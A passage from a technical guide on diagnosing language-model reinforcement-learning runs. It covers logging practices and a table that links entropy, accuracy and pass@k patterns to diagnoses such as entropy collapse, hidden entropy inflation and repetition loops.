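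Verma also recommends saving complete responses with their reward components, parsing errors and whether the length limit cut them off. This lets a trainer calculate a new signal later without repeating the run. The records also help rule out ordinary software faults. For example, if format errors are common in evaluation but absent in training, he suspects the two use different prompt templates.

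### From signals to diagnoses

No single signal is reliable enough to diagnose a run, so the table combines the signals. The patterns for collapse and explosion draw on observed runs, while those for early and hidden noise follow mainly from the calculations above.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely diagnosis | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls, accuracy rises, pass@k and strategies hold | Training is removing errors | Whether validation is still improving |
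| Entropy falls, accuracy levels off, pass@k and strategies fall | Harmful entropy collapse | Whether rollouts are nearly identical |
| Entropy holds or rises, pass@k rises, little probability enters the tail | Useful variety | Whether the gain holds on new problems |
| Average entropy stays flat, tail probability rises | Noise is replacing useful uncertainty | Which tokens are gaining probability |
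| Full entropy rises, plausible-token entropy doesn't, top-p rollouts look clean | Hidden entropy inflation | Unrestricted samples |
| Entropy rises, unrestricted accuracy falls, more groups are all wrong | Entropy inflation that is weakening the reward signal | The strength of the bonus and the share of all-wrong groups |
| Entropy is high at nearly every position, answers are missing, the text makes no sense | Entropy explosion | The last checkpoint from before tail probability rose |
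| Entropy is low, responses hit the length limit, answers are missing | A repetition loop | Repeated phrases in the text |
| Format errors appear only in evaluation | Different prompt templates | The exact text of both prompts |
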